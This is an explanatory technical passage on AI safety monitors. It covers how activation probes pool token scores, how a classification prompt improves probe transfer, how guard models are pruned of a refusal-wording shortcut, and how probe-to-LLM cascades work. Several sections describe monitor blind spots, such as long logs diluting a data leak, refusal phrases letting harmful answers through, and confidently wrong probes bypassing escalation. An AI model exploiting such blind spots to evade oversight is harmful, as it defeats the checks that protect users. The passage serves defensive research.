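Writing matched cases in many formats and checking their labels takes a lot of work. Several remedies leave the training data largely unchanged. They change how a probe combines its token scores, add an instruction before the probe reads the input, switch off parts of a guard model, or pass doubtful cases to a larger model.

### Combining the scores of thousands of tokens

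Much of the trouble that activation probes have with long inputs comes from pooling, the step that combines a probe's token scores into one number.

Suppose the shop's agent produces a log of 10,000 tokens. The 20 tokens in the line that emails Dana's address score +6 each, and every other token scores −2. A harmless log of the same length has one token that scores +6, the word "kill" in a command that stops a frozen program. The probe blocks any input whose final score is above zero. In the two attention rows, each token that scores +6 gets 148 times the weight of a token that doesn't.

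| Pooling | Leak in a 50-token message | Leak in the long log | "Kill" in the harmless log |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | +1.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | +5.9 | −0.2 | −1.9 |
| MultiMax, one head | +6.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Highest 10-token average | +6.0 | +6.0 | −1.2 |
| Highest 10-token average, attention-weighted | +6.0 | +6.0 | +5.5 |

The mean and attention probes catch the leak in the short message but miss it in the log. MultiMax, a design that Kramár and colleagues introduced for Gemini, uses only the highest-scoring token for each head:

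f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Here y_j is the processed activation vector of token j. Each head h has its own learned vector v_h, so different heads can respond to different signs of harm.

Adding harmless text to a prompt cannot lower its maximum token score, but it does create more chances for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 harmless tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, rising to 59% for a prompt of 900,000.

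Averaging over a short window before taking the maximum lowers this risk, because a single odd word has to outweigh its neighbours. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) proposed this rolling-window design in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Kramár and colleagues added attention weights inside each window of 10 tokens. The last row of the table shows that a high weight on the odd word can bring the false alarm back, so the result depends on what the probe has learned about such words.

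The next table gives the errors on Gemini, in percent. None of these probes had long inputs in its training data.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 7.8 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 82.1 |
| Rolling window with attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |

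MultiMax caught nearly every long attack but flagged many harmless inputs. The version with 20 heads flagged most harmless inputs, probably because it adds up 20 maxima that tend to rise with input length. The rolling-window probe avoided both problems. It did almost as well on long inputs as the attention probe that Kramár and colleagues had trained on them, without the 22-fold increase in training cost.

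These figures depend on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight in choosing it, the rolling-window probe missed 10% of the long attacks and 39% of the multi-turn ones. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. The rolling-window probe's advantage over plain attention is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among the best few designs are too small to rank them.

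Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires diverse training data as well as a better design. Pooling solved the problem of length, but the rolling-window probe still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. Pooling only combines the token scores. If the probe has not learned to recognize a gradually escalating request from the activations, no token will score highly, and taking the maximum score will not detect the attack. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples listed in the paper were multi-turn attacks, so adding more might help. The paper compares training with and without long inputs, but makes no such comparison for conversations.

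The best pooling method also depends on what the probe should detect. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. On six outside datasets, mean and attention pooling generally beat the plain maximum and the rolling window. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, whereas a cyberattack request can be contained in one line. Even their attention probe could react to single words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency".

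*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe designed to reduce such keyword alarms in conversations about chemical and biological weapons, where harmless expert questions share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones. During training, the probe averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest window scores, and a penalty discourages isolated peaks in harmless examples. The paper reports a 36% gain over strong earlier probes in the share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false positive rate. On general high-stakes conversations, which are much shorter, the method barely improved on the design it modifies.

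The eight-window rule cannot fully explain the gain, because the windows overlap. Each token normally belongs to 16 windows, so one extreme score can raise all eight that count. The penalty on isolated peaks may therefore matter more than the number of windows.

### An instruction before the probe reads

In Fomin's experiments, the accuracy of probes that read a single token changed by more than 20 points on some datasets depending on which token they read. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) follow the user's message with a short instruction asking the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They then read the activations at the instruction's last token.

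The system processes the instruction on a temporary branch of the model's stored computation, takes the reading and discards the branch, so the model never writes that reply. This adds 29 tokens of processing and doesn't change the answer the user receives.

David and Fomin tested the idea with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation on 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts. They calculated an AUC for each of the nine by comparing its malicious prompts with a shared pool of benign ones. They compared several versions of the instruction to find out which part matters. The table shows the average change in AUC, in points, relative to no instruction.

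| Text added after the message | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Classify by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The labels "A" and "B", which had no stated meaning, improved the ranking about as much as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin conclude that the gain comes from asking the model to classify, whatever the criterion. However, asking Llama to classify by length made the ranking worse, which does not fit that explanation well.

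Named labels matter more at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the Llama probe caught an average of 31% of malicious prompts without an instruction, 22% with an instruction that used the labels A and B, and 51% with one that used "malicious" and "benign". The Gemma probe caught 18%, 35% and 42%, respectively. A company would therefore have good reason to name the real classes, even though this barely changes AUC.

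The instruction had a weak effect on Qwen. Its ranking improved on six of the nine datasets and got worse on three. David and Fomin point out that Qwen's average AUC was already about 94, which left little room for improvement. But that can't explain the small gain at a false positive rate of 1%, where the Qwen probe caught only 30% of malicious prompts without the instruction and 4.5 points more with it. They also ran Qwen, but not Llama, in its "thinking" mode, which may have affected the result.

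The evidence that asking for a classification is what helps is weaker still for probes that pool over all tokens. David and Fomin tested four such designs on the three models. At each model's main layer, the average gain was 1.70 points with the malicious-or-benign instruction and 1.45 points with the fact about the ocean. For these probes, most of the benefit seems to come from adding any text at all.

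These results do not show that the probe recognises harm, and David and Fomin do not claim that they do. The instruction is identical for every input, so it adds no information about any of them. It can only change which information is easy to extract at the tokens that follow the message. The improved ranking does not depend on the words "malicious" and "benign", since A and B also worked, but the probe could still be detecting a sentence pattern that many attack datasets share.

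Measurements on Gemma leave the same question open. For each dataset, David and Fomin calculated the direction in the activations that separates malicious prompts from benign ones. Adding an instruction to classify raised the average cosine similarity between these directions from 0.18 to 0.90. A shared direction helps a probe transfer to new datasets, but it could represent harm, a typical style of request or a mixture of both.

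A useful test would be to repeat the experiment by Wang and colleagues, who replaced harmful content with harmless content but kept the sentence pattern. If a probe with the instruction still flagged those rewrites, it would be relying on the pattern. David and Fomin suggest applying the instruction to a property unrelated to safety, such as the type of task, to see whether it makes every property easier to read. Their datasets contain only chat-style prompts, so the method's effect on tool logs is unknown.

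### Switching off the parts that respond to refusals

Developers can try to remove a known shortcut from a guard model directly. Feng and colleagues tried this with guards that pass a harmful answer when it contains refusal wording.

They left the guard's weights unchanged and gave each attention head and each neuron a switch. (Attention heads combine information from different tokens, while the neurons process each token separately.) The switches M split the guard into a part to keep and a part to remove. Training searches for the split that minimizes:

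L = 10 · L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 · L_size

L_correct is low when the part to keep reproduces the guard's normal outputs on a balanced set of refusals and other answers. L_shortcut is low when the part to remove reproduces the guard's mistakes on 300 harmful examples that it passed only after a refusal was added. L_size discourages removing many components. Feng and colleagues then permanently set the chosen components to zero. These made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total, depending on the guard. The edited guard runs as fast as the original.

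They learned the switches only from answers that began with the refusal. The table shows the average failure rate, in percent, of seven guards before and after the change.

| Position of the refusal | WildGuard's test set | Aegis2 test set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 16.39 → 3.44 | 20.35 → 4.14 |
| Middle | 7.66 → 2.28 | 19.73 → 5.23 |
| End | 12.17 → 2.82 | 25.34 → 6.31 |

The improvement also held for the other positions and the Aegis2 data. On a third dataset, BeaverTails, the average for refusals at the start fell from 17% to 4%. The remaining 3.44% is close to the 4.2% average that harmless control sentences caused in the same seven guards before the change, so little of the effect specific to refusals may be left.

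WildGuard's failure rate on its own test set fell the most with the refusal at the start, from 37.7% to 2.9%. The two GuardReasoner models had the highest rates after the change, at 11.7% and 8.5%.

The guards could still recognise real refusals. For the five that report refusals separately, average F1 on refusal detection fell only from 87.1 to 86.6. The components behind the shortcut therefore seem partly separate from those that identify a refusal.

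Average F1 for harm also stayed about the same on WildGuard's test set, at 75.0 compared with 75.3, but the type of error changed. From the published recall and F1, we can calculate that the smaller Llama Guard went from flagging about 79 of the 1,406 harmless answers to about 168. That guard now flags more answers of every kind, which would reduce its failures with refusals even if the shortcut remained. The larger Qwen3Guard went from about 69 false alarms to 72 while its failure rate fell from 6% to zero, so a general shift toward flagging more answers cannot explain its improvement.

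Feng and colleagues used the same three refusal sentences to learn the switches and to test them, so their results show transfer to new positions and datasets, but not to new wording. The method also requires developers to know the shortcut and have examples of it. When Fomin removed 14 unstable features from a probe, its accuracy on new datasets did not improve. Feng and colleagues had an easier goal, since they measured only the shortcut they set out to remove.

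### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

In a cascade, such as the router that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, a probe passes inputs that score below a lower threshold, blocks those that score above an upper one and sends the rest to a larger model. To choose the two thresholds, they start by sending every input to the larger model. They then assign the probe some of the lowest-scoring or highest-scoring inputs, whichever adds less error for each call avoided, and repeat this until the probe handles every input. Each step gives a pair of thresholds with its own error and number of calls to the larger model, and a developer can choose among these pairs.

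On the Gemini tests, the rolling-window probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for the prompted judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of inputs sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and Kramár and colleagues drew the cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data.

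McKenzie and colleagues also found that a cascade could match a language-model classifier with a third to a half of the compute. For example, using a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain worked as well as using it on every case. Adding a classifier that was worse than the probe still helped, apparently because the two made different mistakes. No cascade beat their best classifier, a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama.

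Their probe's scores were poorly calibrated, so they treated the inputs ranked closest to the median score as the most uncertain and deferred those to a larger model. This works on their test data because half of the cases are high-stakes. In live traffic, where harm is rare, the median score would belong to an ordinary harmless message, so the rule would send routine messages to the larger model and leave many borderline ones to the probe.

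Any cascade that relies on the probe's uncertainty has a more basic weakness. If the probe is confidently wrong, the larger model never receives the case. In the pooling example, the mean probe gave the leak in the long log a score of −1.98, which a sigmoid converts to a 12% probability of harm. With thresholds of 20% and 80%, the cascade would pass the leak without a second check. The attention probe would also miss the leak on its own, but its score of −0.17, or 46%, falls between the thresholds, so the cascade would send the leak to the larger model.

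A new format can produce many confident errors, as the poor calibration of guards on agent logs shows. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the rule that a cascade should ideally follow:

defer if P(larger model is right | x) − P(small model is right | x) > c

Here c is the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify a call to the larger model. Suppose the shop sets c at 10 percentage points. On an ambiguous chat message, the probe is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while the larger model is right 65% of the time. On logs from a new framework, the probe is 95% confident but right only 40% of the time, while the larger model is right 90% of the time. The shop should defer only the logs, but a rule that defers when the probe's confidence is low would defer only the chat message.

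A small model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer to a larger model if that confidence reflects the small model's real accuracy and the larger model is equally reliable on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence can fail when the larger model is good at only some inputs, when labels are noisy, or when the data change. In their experiments on images, rules trained to predict when the larger model would help did better than confidence in these situations, though they warn that such rules can overfit.

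Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, apply this idea to safety probes. They train a second probe to predict how much the larger model would improve the verdict:

value = P_larger(correct label) − P_probe(correct label)

In one example, a user asks how to damage someone's car. The safety probe rated the conversation low-stakes with near certainty, while the larger model correctly rated it high-stakes, so the value of deferring was close to 1. The conversation ranked only 100th out of 128 by uncertainty, so a cascade that deferred the most uncertain fifth did not send it to the larger model, but the second probe did.

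When the cascade could defer up to 35% of inputs, choosing them by predicted value instead of uncertainty raised AUC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8 points. The method also makes fewer calls to the larger model when that model is unreliable. With a second-stage model that was worse than the probe on average, the cascade deferred only about 35% of inputs even when it was allowed to defer 80%. Such models occur in practice, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks.

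However, the comparison gives the new method an advantage. Pona and colleagues trained the safety probe only on synthetic conversations, but trained the value probe on 1,380 labelled examples from the same four datasets as the test. McKenzie and colleagues had found that as few as 32 labelled examples from a new setting noticeably improved a safety probe, so some of the 4-point gain may come from the extra data, which would not be available when a new format first appears. The value probe also reads the same model's activations as the safety probe, so an unfamiliar format could cause errors in both.

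*Gatekeeper* (2025) fine-tunes the small model instead of adding another one. The training spreads the model's confidence evenly over the possible labels whenever its answer is wrong, so that a confidence rule will defer those cases to the larger model. This can only lower confidence on the kinds of error that occur in the fine-tuning data. A company that has just adopted a new agent framework would be safer sending all the new logs to the larger model, whatever the probe's score, until it has labelled enough of them to test the probe.
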